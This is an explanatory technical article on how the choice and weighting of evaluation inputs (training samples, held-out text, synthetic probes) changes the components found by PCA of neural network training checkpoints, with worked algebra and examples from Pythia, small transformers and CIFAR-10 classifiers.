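# Choosing and Weighting the Evaluation Inputs for PCA of Training Checkpoints

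## What is checkpoint-trajectory PCA, and where do the evaluation inputs enter?

Checkpoint-trajectory PCA, also called trajectory PCA or essential dynamics, summarises how a neural network's behaviour changes during training. An analyst takes copies of the network from many points in training, runs each copy on the same fixed set of inputs, and records the outputs. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a large table of numbers varies most, then reduces these outputs to a handful of curves over training time. Researchers look for stages in the curves, such as a period when a language model learns common word pairs and a later one when it starts to copy patterns from its prompt.

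The analyst chooses the evaluation inputs. A network may change a lot on some inputs and hardly at all on others, so different sets can give different curves for the same training run. Few papers have compared different sets, so much of what we can say about the choice rests on some short algebra.

### Checkpoints, outputs and behaviours

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's parameters at one step of training. Developers often space checkpoints unevenly. For example, EleutherAI released the language model Pythia-1.4B with its training history. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) lists 154 checkpoints from a single run of this model: the untrained network at step 0, then the powers of two from 1 to 512, then one every 1,000 steps.

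A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it outputs a number, called a logit, for every token type in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. The per-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that assigned equal probability to 5,000 token types would have a loss of about 8.5 at every position, and one that gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. PCA can be applied to either logits or per-token losses. Olsson and colleagues (2022) used per-token losses in an early application to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

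In-context learning is the use of information in the prompt to improve predictions, without any change to the model's parameters. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures it by subtracting the average loss at the 50th token of a text from the average loss at the 500th, so a more negative number means the earlier text helps the model more. Induction is a simple case. If the tokens A B appeared earlier in a text, the model predicts B when A appears again. For example, when the surname Dursley, split into the tokens D, urs and ley, appears a second time, a model capable of induction can copy urs and ley from the first occurrence.

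Memorization is prediction that depends on having trained on a particular example or a particular finite set of tasks. In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar (2026) isolates it with a task that gives each training sequence a fixed random label. No rule connects the sequences to the labels, so a network can fit the labels only by storing them.

These behaviours appear on different inputs. A network can't use induction on a text without repetition, because there is nothing to copy, and good predictions on text it never trained on don't show that it can recite text it did train on.

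### From outputs to components

Suppose there are T checkpoints and N inputs, and the network returns m numbers for each input. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes the full procedure. The first step is to join each checkpoint's outputs on all the inputs into one row of Nm numbers. Stacking the rows gives a table with one row per checkpoint. The analyst then centres each column by subtracting its mean over the checkpoints. This leaves only the changes between checkpoints, so an input on which the network gave the same output at every checkpoint becomes a block of zeros, even if the output itself is interesting.

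The last step is a singular value decomposition, which factors the centred table X into three matrices:

X = U S Vᵀ

The columns of U are orthonormal, as are those of V, and S is diagonal with singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …. Each component is a direction of output change. Its loadings, a column of V, show how strongly each input and output coordinate contributes to that direction. Its scores, the corresponding column of US, give each checkpoint's position along the direction, and researchers interpret the curve of these scores plotted against training time. The component's explained variance is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all squared singular values.

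A case with three checkpoints, two inputs and one output number per input is small enough to do by hand.

| Checkpoint | Output on A | Output on B | A, centred | B, centred | First-component score, equal weights | First-component score, B counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1.41 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1.41 |

The output climbs steadily on input A. On input B it rises and then falls back, as it might if the network learned a behaviour and later lost it. The two centred columns are orthogonal (their products sum to zero), so each component here loads on only one input. With real outputs, the loadings usually spread over thousands of columns. The squares sum to 8 in A's column and 6 in B's. With equal weights, the first component is therefore the steady climb, with a loading of 1 on A and 0 on B, and it explains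 8/14 (57%) of the variance. The second component is the rise and fall, which explains the other 43%.

If the set includes input B twice, the sum for B doubles to 12 and the rise and fall becomes the first component, with 60% of the total. An analyst who looks only at the leading curve will then describe a different training run, even though the network and its checkpoints have not changed.

### The identity for G

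The same thing happens in general, and one line of algebra shows how. Write Fᵢ for the centred T-by-m block of columns that belongs to input i, and wᵢ for that input's weight, a number that is zero or more. Variance is quadratic in the outputs, so giving an input the weight wᵢ means multiplying its columns by the square root of wᵢ. The weighted table is then

X = [√w₁ F₁, √w₂ F₂, …, √w_N F_N]

and its product with its own transpose is

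G = XXᵀ = Σᵢ wᵢ FᵢFᵢᵀ

That product multiplies each block only by its own transpose, so it has no cross terms between inputs. Substituting the decomposition X = USVᵀ gives G = US²Uᵀ, since VᵀV is the identity matrix. The columns of U are therefore the eigenvectors of G, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. This means G determines the explained variances and the scores, apart from the scores' arbitrary signs.

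G is the temporal Gram matrix. It has one row and one column per checkpoint, and each entry is the weighted sum, over the inputs, of the inner product between the centred outputs at two checkpoints. Once the checkpoints and the output numbers are fixed, the evaluation inputs affect the scores only through this sum. Including an input adds its matrix FᵢFᵢᵀ to the sum. Leaving it out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and repeating it k times is the same as giving it a weight of k. *The ACT (STATIS method)* describes a sum of the same form, used in statistics to compare several tables of measurements. Its "compromise" matrix of scalar products between observations is a weighted sum of the matrices from the separate tables.

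By the identity, the total variance is the sum over inputs of wᵢ times the squared size of Fᵢ, so an input's share depends on both its weight and how far its outputs moved. Inputs with equal weights can therefore have unequal influence. In the table above, A and B had the same weight, but A had 57% of the variance because its output moved further.

Every score curve is also a linear combination of the table's columns. If a change doesn't show up on any of the chosen inputs, no weighting will reveal it. Centring leaves at most T − 1 components with any variance, however many inputs there are, which is why the three checkpoints in the example gave two.

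Computing the loadings requires more than G, because they refer to individual inputs. The part of a component's loadings that belongs to input i is √wᵢ Fᵢᵀu/s, where u is the component's column of U and s is its singular value. The scores depend only on G, so an analyst can store one T-by-T matrix for each group of inputs, add the matrices up under any weights, and get new scores without running the network again.

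Leaving all the weights at 1 is as much a choice as any other weighting. If the analyst draws inputs at random from some body of text, equal weights count every kind of input in proportion to how often it appears there. Hoogland and colleagues state explicitly that, as the number of inputs grows, the plain sum over inputs becomes an average over the distribution the inputs came from. Drawing inputs from another distribution gives the same G in the limit as reweighting the original sample to match that distribution, provided that the original sample covers everything the new distribution contains.

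### From proteins to transformers

The name essential dynamics comes from the simulation of proteins, where the question of weights arose early. Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen (1993), in *Essential Dynamics of Proteins*, simulated the enzyme lysozyme for up to a nanosecond and recorded the positions of its atoms at regular intervals, which gave them a matrix with a row for each moment and a column for each atomic coordinate. They found that most of the movement took place along a few directions, which they called the essential subspace. Hayward (2023) says in a review that the method is PCA, named for this feature of protein motion.

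Physicists commonly weight atoms by mass when they analyse vibrations, but Amadei and colleagues deliberately chose not to. The manual of GROMACS, a widely used simulation program, describes both options in *Covariance analysis*, where each coordinate is multiplied by either the square root of its atom's mass or one. This factor plays the same role as √wᵢ in the previous derivation, with atoms in place of inputs.

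Amadei and colleagues also tried two selections of columns on the simulation in water. One used the 387 coordinates of the alpha carbons, a single atom per link of the protein chain, and the other used all 3,792 atomic coordinates. Covering 90% of the motion took 20 directions in the small set and 35 in the large one. When the researchers restricted the all-atom directions to the alpha carbons, the first eight matched the first eight from the small set. So the leading components stayed the same when the number of columns changed roughly tenfold. This is encouraging for anyone choosing a subset of inputs, but only by analogy. Chemical bonds tie a protein's atoms together, so a few atoms along the backbone carry much of the information about the rest. Nothing comparable guarantees that a network's output on a news story moves together with its output on a repeated string of random tokens.

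The fullest early use of the method on transformer outputs is in the first version of the paper by Hoogland and colleagues, who trained two small models. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on a subset of the Pile, a large collection of text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression in context. It received pairs of an input vector x and a number y, related by a hidden linear rule plus noise, and had to predict the next y from the earlier pairs.

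For the language model, they fixed 10,000 randomly chosen tokens, each from its own sequence and position, and recorded one logit per token at every checkpoint, so each checkpoint was a row of 10,000 numbers. It is unclear from the paper's description of this step whether the sequences came from the training data or from held-out text. Since softmax ignores a constant added to all the logits at a position, a single raw logit can drift without changing the model's predictions, and that drift would still count as variance.

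For the regression model, they drew 1,024 sequences and recorded all 80 output numbers for each at 5,000 evenly spaced checkpoints. That makes 81,920 columns. Only eight of the 80 numbers are predictions of y. The loss does not depend on the other 72, so nine tenths of the columns hold quantities that training did not directly shape. Those columns may have changed very little, in which case they hardly matter, but they had the same weight in the sum as the predictions. Choosing the columns therefore means choosing output coordinates as well as inputs.

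The three leading components explained 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance for the language model, and 65%, 8% and 5% for the regression model. Both sets total 78%, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem that training follows a few main directions, because Brownian motion in many dimensions, a random walk with no stages, also puts most of its variance into a few components. Hoogland and colleagues give an expected share of 61% for the first component of Brownian motion. In a long random walk, a component's share is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, so the next two should explain about 15% and 7%. The language model's figures are close to these.

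The scores of a random walk are smooth waves. The paper treats such waves as the null hypothesis, so a turning point in a curve is not by itself evidence of an event in training. In the paper's own runs, the scores looked like those waves only for certain stretches. Evidence for real stages therefore has to come from the detailed shape of the scores and from the inputs on which a component loads, and a large explained variance adds little. The paper also warns that a gentle bend can look like a sharp corner where the checkpoints are too far apart.

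Hoogland and colleagues removed this material on essential dynamics from the published version of their paper, which they renamed *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They explained in a note that they had developed it in a separate paper, by Carroll and colleagues, so the removal is not a retraction. But that paper deals with linear regression, so the first version of the preprint is still the reference for the language model's components and the 10,000 tokens used to compute them.

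### Decomposing parameter updates instead

Researchers can look for the main directions of training without any evaluation inputs. Honarvar takes the differences between the parameters at successive checkpoints, stacks them as columns of a matrix, and applies a singular value decomposition. The resulting directions, which Honarvar calls modes, are patterns in which many parameters move together. Ranking the modes by how much the parameters move requires no inputs, and the same training run always gives the same modes if the checkpoints and parameterization stay the same.

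Ranking modes by parameter movement does not show how each mode affects the network's behaviour. To measure this, Honarvar computes how the outputs on a given input would change if the parameters moved slightly along the mode (a Jacobian-vector product), and multiplies the result by the distance that training moved along it. A mode's "behavioral energy" is the squared size of this effect, summed over a chosen set of inputs. In Honarvar's experiments, a few modes account for most of the output change, and they need not be the ones with the most parameter movement.

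In checkpoint-trajectory PCA, the evaluation inputs therefore determine the components, through G. The decomposition of updates computes its modes before any input is used, so changing the inputs can reorder the modes by their effect on behaviour but cannot alter their directions.

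## What do training samples, held-out text and synthetic inputs each show?

The evaluation inputs affect the scores only through their contributions to G, so choosing a set of inputs means choosing which of the network's changes to add up. Analysts usually choose from training samples, which the network trained on; held-out text, which comes from the same distribution but was not used in training; and synthetic inputs, which are built to elicit one behaviour, for example by repeating a random sequence of tokens.

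Whether an input counts as a training sample, held-out text or a synthetic input depends on the training run. A string of random tokens is a synthetic input for a model trained on web pages, but an ordinary training sample for a small transformer trained only on such strings. Many experiments on training dynamics use small networks trained entirely on artificial data. For the regression transformers of Hoogland and colleagues, for example, a freshly drawn sequence of numbers is the counterpart of held-out text.

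### Training samples

PCA on training samples shows how the network's outputs changed on the data it was trained on. The best reason to use these samples is to detect memorization of particular examples, which can't appear anywhere else. If a network learned to reproduce a certain page, the change appears in its outputs on that page or on copies of it.

The main weakness of training samples is that loss on them falls both when the model memorizes the text and when it learns something more general, such as grammar. The two effects can't be separated from the loss curve.

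At an early checkpoint, the network may not yet have trained on a given training sample. Image classifiers often make hundreds of passes over their training set, so nearly every checkpoint comes after the network has trained on every image. Language models often make only one pass, so each text is new to the network until its own training step. If an analyst draws 10,000 texts at random from the training data of such a run, the network has trained on none of them at the start, about half at the midpoint and all of them at the end.

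A short calculation shows what this does to the components. Let time run from 0 to 1, and suppose that each text's output jumps by one unit at that text's own training step, stays there, and changes in no other way. Write hᵢ(t) for the output on text i, which is 0 before the jump and 1 after it. The product hᵢ(s)hᵢ(t) equals 1 only if the jump came before both s and t. With training steps spread evenly over the run, the average over many texts is

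(1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ(s)hᵢ(t) ≈ min(s, t)

This is the covariance of Brownian motion. With evenly spaced checkpoints, the scores and explained variances are therefore those expected of a random walk, so PCA would not distinguish thousands of sudden memorization events from the null hypothesis.

If the network soon forgets each text, the jumps become short pulses that rarely overlap, and the variance spreads thinly over many components. Neither case produces a curve that shows a memorization stage at a recognisable time. The calculation is an idealisation, because real jumps differ in size and are added to changes that all the texts share. It is still a good reason to record the training step of every sample, so that the analyst can align the texts by that step or compare them with matched unseen texts.

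### Held-out text

Held-out text shows the changes that carry over to new text from the same distribution. It is also a control for training samples. If the developers split the data at random, the two sets are statistically interchangeable before training, so a systematic difference between their Gram matrices must come from training on only one of them.

An analyst can also reserve a second held-out sample to check choices made on the first. Using 51 checkpoints of the language model Pythia-70M, Honarvar ranked the parameter modes by their effect on 128 texts from the Pile's validation split, then scored the result on 128 texts from the test split without changing any settings. The top 20 of the 50 modes reproduced the change in the logits with an R² of 0.967, so the ranking generalized well to a new sample from the same distribution.

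Yet the 20-mode reconstruction matched the model's top prediction on none of the test texts. R² measures fit across all 50,304 logits, while the top prediction depends only on which logit is largest. PCA on full logit vectors has the same problem with any inputs, because a direction can explain much of the variance but have little effect on which token the model would choose.

Held-out text is blind to the memorization of particular training texts, provided that it really is unseen. For text from the web, that is a lot to ask. Licences, news stories and famous quotations exist in many copies, and a random split puts some copies on each side. If a fraction q of the held-out texts have copies in the training data, the average Gram matrix is the mixture

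G(held-out) = (1 − q) G(unseen) + q G(copied)

Suppose 5% of the texts have copies, and the outputs on these texts have ten times the variance of the others. These texts then supply about a third of the total variance (0.05 × 10 = 0.5, out of 0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45). An analyst could easily mistake a component based on them for a general improvement.

Near-duplicates are harder to find, and even controlled experiments can contain them. In one of Honarvar's tests, small transformers learned induction from 864 short sequences and were tested on 216 others. Each sequence contained an anchor token, the target that followed it, and filler. Every pairing of anchor and target occurred in both sets, so the test sequences were new only in their filler and the anchor's position.

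Whether an input is held out also depends on whether the unit is the sequence or the task. Carroll and colleagues trained regression transformers on sequences generated from a fixed list of hidden linear rules, which they call tasks. The lists ranged from one task to 32,768, and another model received a new task for every sequence. For PCA they drew 512 new sequences from a single task that all the finite lists shared. These sequences were almost certainly not in the training data, but most of the networks had trained on the task. The second component tracked the difference between a predictor that uses the list of tasks and ridge regression, which works for any task. So sequences held out from training still revealed memorization, because the networks had memorized tasks. To see only what generalizes to new tasks, an analyst would have to hold out the tasks as well.

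### The same image networks on training and test images

The closest thing to a direct comparison of two evaluation sets comes from image classification. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained 2,296 network configurations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The configurations differed in architecture, size, optimizer, regularization, data augmentation and random starting weights. The researchers took about 70 checkpoints from each, for 151,407 models in all, and analysed the models' predictions separately on the 50,000 training images and the 10,000 test images.

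Their method is a relative of PCA that starts from distances between models. For two models u and v, the distance is

d(u, v) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pᵤⁿ(c) pᵥⁿ(c))

where pᵤⁿ(c) is the probability that model u gives to class c for image n. The distance is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Centring the matrix of distances and computing its eigenvectors gives coordinates for every model. With squared Euclidean distances between outputs instead, the same steps would give the scores from G. Since d is an average over images, the centred matrix is also an average of one matrix per image, so the evaluation set enters here in the same additive way.

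The first three dimensions captured 76% of the explained stress on the training images and 63% on the test images. The first 50 captured 98% and 95%, respectively. Explained stress measures how well the dimensions preserve the centred distances. Its formula uses the squares of the eigenvalues, so these percentages aren't comparable with shares of variance from ordinary PCA.

The two embeddings agreed in their broad shape. Training began near uniform guessing in both, and a model's progress toward the correct labels on the training images predicted its progress on the test images almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). Mao and colleagues also placed the test predictions in coordinates computed from the training images. Ten of these coordinates accounted for 52% of the pairwise distances, compared with 56% for coordinates fitted to the test images. However, the placement formula uses some terms from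 the training distances, which may produce part of the agreement.

The networks finished in nearly the same place on the training images but far apart on the test images. For all six architectures, the median training error was between 0% and 1.5%, while the median test error ranged from 9.6% for a large residual network to 39.7% for a fully connected one. Each architecture also followed a more distinctive path on the test images. For two of the architectures, the test images separated runs with data augmentation from those without it much more clearly than the training images did.

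Mao and colleagues also trained networks to fit CIFAR-10 images with randomly assigned labels. No rule connected the images to the labels, so the networks had nothing to learn that would help on new images. The networks' predictions on the test images still moved along only a few main directions. A low-dimensional trajectory on held-out inputs is therefore not evidence that a network learned a rule, and the analyst also needs to check accuracy or loss on those inputs.

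It is uncertain how far the comparison carries over to language models. The networks were small image classifiers that mostly trained for 200 passes over the data, so seen and unseen inputs probably differed much more than they would after a single pass. The embedding also pooled thousands of networks, so part of the gap between 76% and 63% may reflect differences between architectures rather than a difference within any one run.

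A later paper by the same group, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025), offers a partial explanation for the agreement. It studies linear regression trained by gradient descent, where each step multiplies the error along the k-th eigenvector of the training inputs' correlation matrix by 1 − αλₖ. Here α is the learning rate and λₖ is the eigenvalue. In the image, text and sound data examined, a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. The network learns those directions first, and they account for most of the movement.

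The algebra extends to an input x from outside the training set. Gradient descent only ever adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the prediction on x changes by

fₜ(x) − f₀(x) = Σₖ cₖ(x) [1 − (1 − αλₖ)ᵗ]

The curves in square brackets depend only on the training data. The new input affects only the coefficients cₖ(x), which depend on how much of x lies along each direction of the training inputs. In a linear model, the outputs for training samples, held-out inputs and synthetic inputs are therefore mixtures of the same curves in different proportions, and the output for an input orthogonal to every training input doesn't change during training. Deep networks change their internal features as they learn, so the linear result is only a guide for them, but it makes the agreement between the two image embeddings less surprising.

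### Synthetic inputs

Synthetic inputs show whether a model can perform a chosen behaviour when the input calls for it. Natural text rarely isolates a behaviour. When a model predicts the second "Dursley" in a passage, it may have copied the name from earlier in the passage or memorized the book. A random token sequence followed by a repeat of itself has no grammar and almost certainly does not appear in the training data, so the model can predict the second half well only by copying the first. The section "Which inputs bring out in-context learning?" covers repeated-sequence and few-shot probes.

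With synthetic inputs, the analyst knows the right answer and can make as many examples as needed. But a behaviour the model can produce on them may not matter much in practice. For example, a model might copy random tokens perfectly but rarely need to do so in ordinary text.

More seriously, outputs on synthetic inputs can change a great deal without affecting outputs on natural text. Training does little to directly constrain a language model's predictions for random strings, so these may vary widely during training as a side effect of other learning, and G includes those changes. In the linear model, doubling the size of an input doubles its output change and quadruples its contribution to G, whether or not the network ever receives such an input in use.

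Some evidence suggests that parameters keep moving long after predictions on natural text have settled. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) followed Pythia models of five sizes on 10,000 texts from the Pile. They recorded the log-probability each checkpoint gave to each text and measured how far the models moved between steps 120,000 and 130,000. Doubling the elapsed steps roughly doubled the squared distance in parameter space, as in Brownian motion. In log-probability space, the squared distance grew as a power of elapsed steps with an exponent of only 0.15 to 0.33. At a typical exponent of 0.2, doubling the steps increased the squared distance by about 15%.

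Kishino and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of these models stabilises early, but their result covers only text like the Pile, the models' training data. Training keeps correcting the predictions on such text. It makes no comparable correction to outputs on random strings, so those outputs could well keep changing as the parameters continue to drift. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test because the checkpoints are public.

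A failure on a synthetic input is also ambiguous, since the model may lack the behaviour or the strange format may have caused the failure. One useful control is a scrambled version of the input with the same tokens but no repetition, where a real copying ability should give no advantage. Another is natural text containing the same pattern, to check whether the change appears there at about the same time.

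Combining synthetic and natural inputs in one matrix can also let a few synthetic inputs dominate the components. For example, if the centred outputs have an average squared size of 1 on 1,000 natural texts and 20 on 100 synthetic inputs, the synthetic inputs make up 9% of the set but account for 2,000 of the 3,000 units of variance. If the synthetic inputs all test the same behaviour, their outputs probably move together as well, and the first component will be little more than the learning curve for that behaviour. Normalising each block of inputs is one remedy, but it has its own drawbacks. It is simpler to compute a separate Gram matrix for each set and examine its components before combining the sets.

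### Copying, induction and random labels

Honarvar's experiments with 675 small transformers give some indirect evidence of how much the behaviour itself affects the number of directions. The models were trained on three artificial tasks, with 225 models for each. In the copying task, the model had to predict the visible final token. In the induction task, it had to predict the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the final one. In the third task, it had to memorize random labels. The models for each task had one to three layers and covered 15 combinations of sequence length and vocabulary size, with five random seeds for each configuration.

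To summarise how widely the output change was spread over the parameter modes, Honarvar used the participation ratio. If mode k has a share ρₖ of the total behavioral energy, the ratio is

PR = 1 / Σₖ ρₖ²

The participation ratio equals 1 when one mode has all the energy, and n when n modes have equal shares. Shares of 50%, 25% and 25% give about 2.7. Halfway through training, at step 50,000, the average ratio was 3.8 for copying, 11.0 for induction and 13.0 for random labels. Every model ended with perfect accuracy on its training sequences, so final accuracy can't explain the differences.

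The experiment doesn't test whether copying inputs give a PCA with fewer components than memorized inputs do. Each task had its own models, so changing the task also changed the training run. The participation ratio also counts modes, which are directions in parameter space computed separately for each run, rather than components of G.

Honarvar also made the measurements on the training sequences and used no test set in this part of the study. Each model had at least about 13,000 parameters and only 30 to 240 sequences to learn. A transformer of that size could plausibly store 30 answers, so perfect training accuracy doesn't show that the induction models used induction. The ratios for induction and random labels are also close compared with their standard deviations of 3.9 and 3.2. A better test of input choice would train one model on a mixture of all three tasks and evaluate its checkpoints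 on each task separately.

### The missing comparison for language models

A direct test would run the same checkpoints of a language model on training samples, held-out text and synthetic inputs, and compare the resulting scores. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, though a small one may have gone unnoticed.

Kishino and colleagues found that different random subsets of 10,000 texts from the Pile gave highly consistent estimates of the distances between models, but they say they did not examine texts from a different domain. They also removed texts whose log-probabilities varied irregularly across checkpoints. This filter is a reasonable guard against faulty data, but it might also discard a text that a model had suddenly memorized.

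Carroll and colleagues note that their method could take inputs from outside the training distribution, but the PCA they report uses only the shared task. They also tracked the loss on new tasks. For models trained on 16 to 128 tasks, this loss fell and later rose again, and its minimum coincided with a turning point in the second principal component. Turning points can arise in a random walk, so they relied on the separate loss curve to interpret this one. Anyone who runs PCA on one set of inputs can make the same check by measuring the loss on another.

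No one has yet run the full comparison, so the arguments for each set rely mostly on definitions and on the algebra of G. The controls below follow from the failures described above.

| Evaluation set | Question | Blind spot | Needed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training samples | How did outputs change on the material the network had to fit? | Memorization and general learning look alike | Held-out text from the same distribution, and the training step of every sample |
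| Held-out text | Which changes carry over to new text from that distribution? | Memorization of particular training texts | A search for duplicates and near-duplicates, and loss on the same texts |
| Synthetic inputs | Is a chosen behaviour available when the input calls for it? | Whether the change matters on natural text | Scrambled inputs with the same tokens, and natural text with the same pattern |
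| Natural and synthetic inputs together | Which changes are largest across the whole mixture? | Behaviours on the set whose outputs move less | A separate Gram matrix and PCA for each set |

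## Why do frequent token types dominate the variance?

Training samples and held-out text both consist mostly of the same few common words. If an analyst draws positions at random from either one and weights them equally, G will consist largely of predictions about those words. Frequent tokens also dominate the variance because a language model learns token frequencies very early, which moves its outputs a long way on almost every input at once. If the analyst records full logits, thousands of vocabulary entries also add to the variance, including many that never affect what the model would predict. The section "How do weights and strata change the components?" covers remedies by weighting.

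### Zipf's law

Zipf's law is the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. For a vocabulary of V types, the type at rank r fills a share

p(r) = 1 / (rH), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/V ≈ ln V + 0.58

of all positions. Pythia-70M outputs 50,304 logits. With that many types, H is about 11.4. The most common type then fills 9% of positions, the top 100 fill 45%, and the top 2,500 fill 74%. The other 47,804 types share what is left.

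Real text comes close to the share the formula predicts. Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, found that the 2,500 most common words cover 74.4% of FineWeb-Edu and 75.5% of OpenWebText, two collections of web text. The match is partly coincidental, because the predicted share depends on the number of types. Chung and Kim counted words, but a tokenizer with 24,000 entries encoded over 95% of these common words as single tokens, so the figures for tokens should be similar. A larger vocabulary mostly adds rare types. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) found that the proportion of low-frequency token types in a set of film reviews grew with vocabulary size.

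Under the formula, a random sample of 10,000 positions would contain the most common type about 880 times and the type at rank 10,000 less than once on average. The next section covers the sampling error this causes.

### A stratum's share of the variance

A stratum is a group of inputs with some property in common, such as a frequent target token. The share of the total variance that comes from a stratum S is the sum of its inputs' shares:

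share(S) = Σ_{i in S} wᵢ tr(FᵢFᵢᵀ) / tr(G)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so tr(FᵢFᵢᵀ) is the sum of the squared entries of Fᵢ. It measures how far, in squared terms, the outputs on input i moved over all of training.

Suppose an analyst divides equally weighted positions into three groups, with the following invented numbers.

| Group | Share of positions | Mean squared movement | Product | Share of variance |
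|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 60% | 4 | 2.40 | 83% |
| Middling | 39% | 1 | 0.39 | 14% |
| Rare | 1% | 9 | 0.09 | 3% |

The rare inputs have the largest mean squared movement, more than twice that of the common ones, but they contribute only 3% of the variance. To contribute as much variance as the common inputs, they would need a mean squared movement of 240, which means their outputs would have to move almost eight times as far as those on common inputs.

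A group with a small share of the total variance can still have a large share of a particular component. For a component with column u and singular value s, the group's share is the sum of wᵢ‖Fᵢᵀu‖² over its inputs, divided by s². If the outputs on the rare group change when nothing else does, the group can account for almost all of one component. That component would explain at most 3% of the total variance, so an analyst who plots only the first two or three components would probably miss it.

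### What a language model learns first

An untrained language model gives every token type roughly the same probability. It can improve quickly by learning the unigram distribution, which is how often each type occurs regardless of context. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reported that all four models it examined approached this distribution early in training and then moved away from it.

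Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, estimate when this stage occurs in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The predictions stayed close to uniform until about step 16, then shifted to the unigram distribution by about step 256, within the first 0.2% of the 143,000 training steps.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same early stage in 1,418 checkpoints from transformers and two other kinds of network. At each checkpoint, they tried to predict the log-probability the model gave to each word using the word's frequency, its probability given the four words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context. When the effect of frequency peaked, these three quantities explained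 between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model.

That figure describes variance across words at a single checkpoint, while PCA decomposes variance across checkpoints. The two are connected because an untrained model gives nearly the same log-probability to every word. If the log-probabilities closely follow word frequency at a later checkpoint, most of the change up to then must follow it too. Michaelov and colleagues used only uncapitalised words that were single tokens in every model, so their test set probably contains fewer rare words and names than ordinary text.

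In the published version of the paper by Hoogland and colleagues, a two-layer language model first learned which token tends to follow which. By about step 900, its predictions were close to those of a bigram model, which uses only the current token. From step 900 to 6,500, it learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use information about position. The parts of the network that perform induction formed between steps 6,500 and 17,000. The researchers set the stage boundaries from the geometry of the loss landscape and then looked for changes in behaviour, so the order doesn't depend on PCA. Other random seeds gave similar stages, but they do not claim that every transformer goes through them.

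The test loss fell by 2.33 while the model learned word pairs, by 1.22 while it learned longer sequences and by 0.58 while induction formed. The early stages probably moved the outputs furthest, but a small average drop can come from large drops at a few positions. If the whole 0.58 came from a tenth of the positions, the loss there would have fallen by 5.8, and the mean squared change would be ten times what an even drop would give. Induction helps only where text repeats, so its contribution to the variance could well be larger than you would expect from its average effect on the loss.

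### Target, context and vocabulary coordinate

"Frequent token type" can refer to the target (the token that actually comes next), the context before it, or a vocabulary coordinate in the output. The relevant meaning depends on what the analyst records.

Per-token loss depends directly on the target token. Suppose a model with 50,304 token types moves from uniform guessing to an exact unigram distribution that follows Zipf's law. Its loss would change as follows.

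| Rank of the target | Loss when guessing uniformly | Loss with unigram predictions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 2.4 | −8.4 |
| 100 | 10.8 | 7.0 | −3.8 |
| 2,500 | 10.8 | 10.3 | −0.6 |
| 50,304 | 10.8 | 13.3 | +2.4 |

The loss falls a lot on the most common targets, hardly changes on those at frequency rank 2,500, and rises on the rarest. Frequent targets fill more positions, and their loss also changes more, so the 100 most common types account for about 91% of the squared change in loss, although they fill 45% of the positions.

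With full logits, the target token doesn't affect the calculation, because the network computes its logits from the context alone. If the earlier text is the same and ends in "the", the model returns the same logits whether the next word is "house" or "heron". An analyst can still sort the inputs by target frequency, but this only groups contexts by the token that followed them.

Context frequency matters most while the model is learning word pairs. A bigram model makes the same prediction after every occurrence of "of", so those positions contribute identical matrices to G. The last token of each context was the target one position earlier, so last tokens follow the same skewed distribution as targets. Each common last token therefore contributes many copies of the same change.

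Each vocabulary coordinate, by contrast, appears once per input, however rare its token type. The 2,500 most common types make up only 5% of the coordinates, but in the idealised shift to the unigram distribution, their logits account for about half of the squared change after each context's mean logit is subtracted. The other half comes from tens of thousands of rarer types. Saying that frequent types "dominate" here would be misleading without adding that the model has learned the frequency distribution as a whole.

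### Shared timing and a single component

A change can supply a lot of variance and still be spread over many components. What puts it into one component is timing. Suppose that the outputs on every input follow the same curve h over the checkpoints, where h has mean zero and length one, and that aᵢ lists how far each output coordinate for input i moves along it. Then

Fᵢ = h aᵢᵀ and FᵢFᵢᵀ = ‖aᵢ‖² h hᵀ

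The sum over inputs is a multiple of the matrix h hᵀ, so all the variance belongs to one component with h as its score curve. The sum does not depend on the direction of aᵢ, so the outputs on two inputs can move in opposite directions and still contribute to the same component, provided they move with the same timing.

The shift to unigram predictions is close to this case because it barely depends on the context. Fehlauer and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They measured how much models trained from different random seeds disagreed in their predictions for each context. This disagreement varied little between contexts up to about step 256 and much more afterwards. Later in training, predictions for frequent tokens remained fairly similar across seeds. For infrequent tokens, the models ended up further apart than they had been before training, so a component that loads mainly on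 rare targets may not reappear in a second run.

The checkpoint schedule also affects how much an early change counts. If an output jumps by d after the first k of T checkpoints and otherwise stays constant, its squared size after centring is

d² k(T − k) / T

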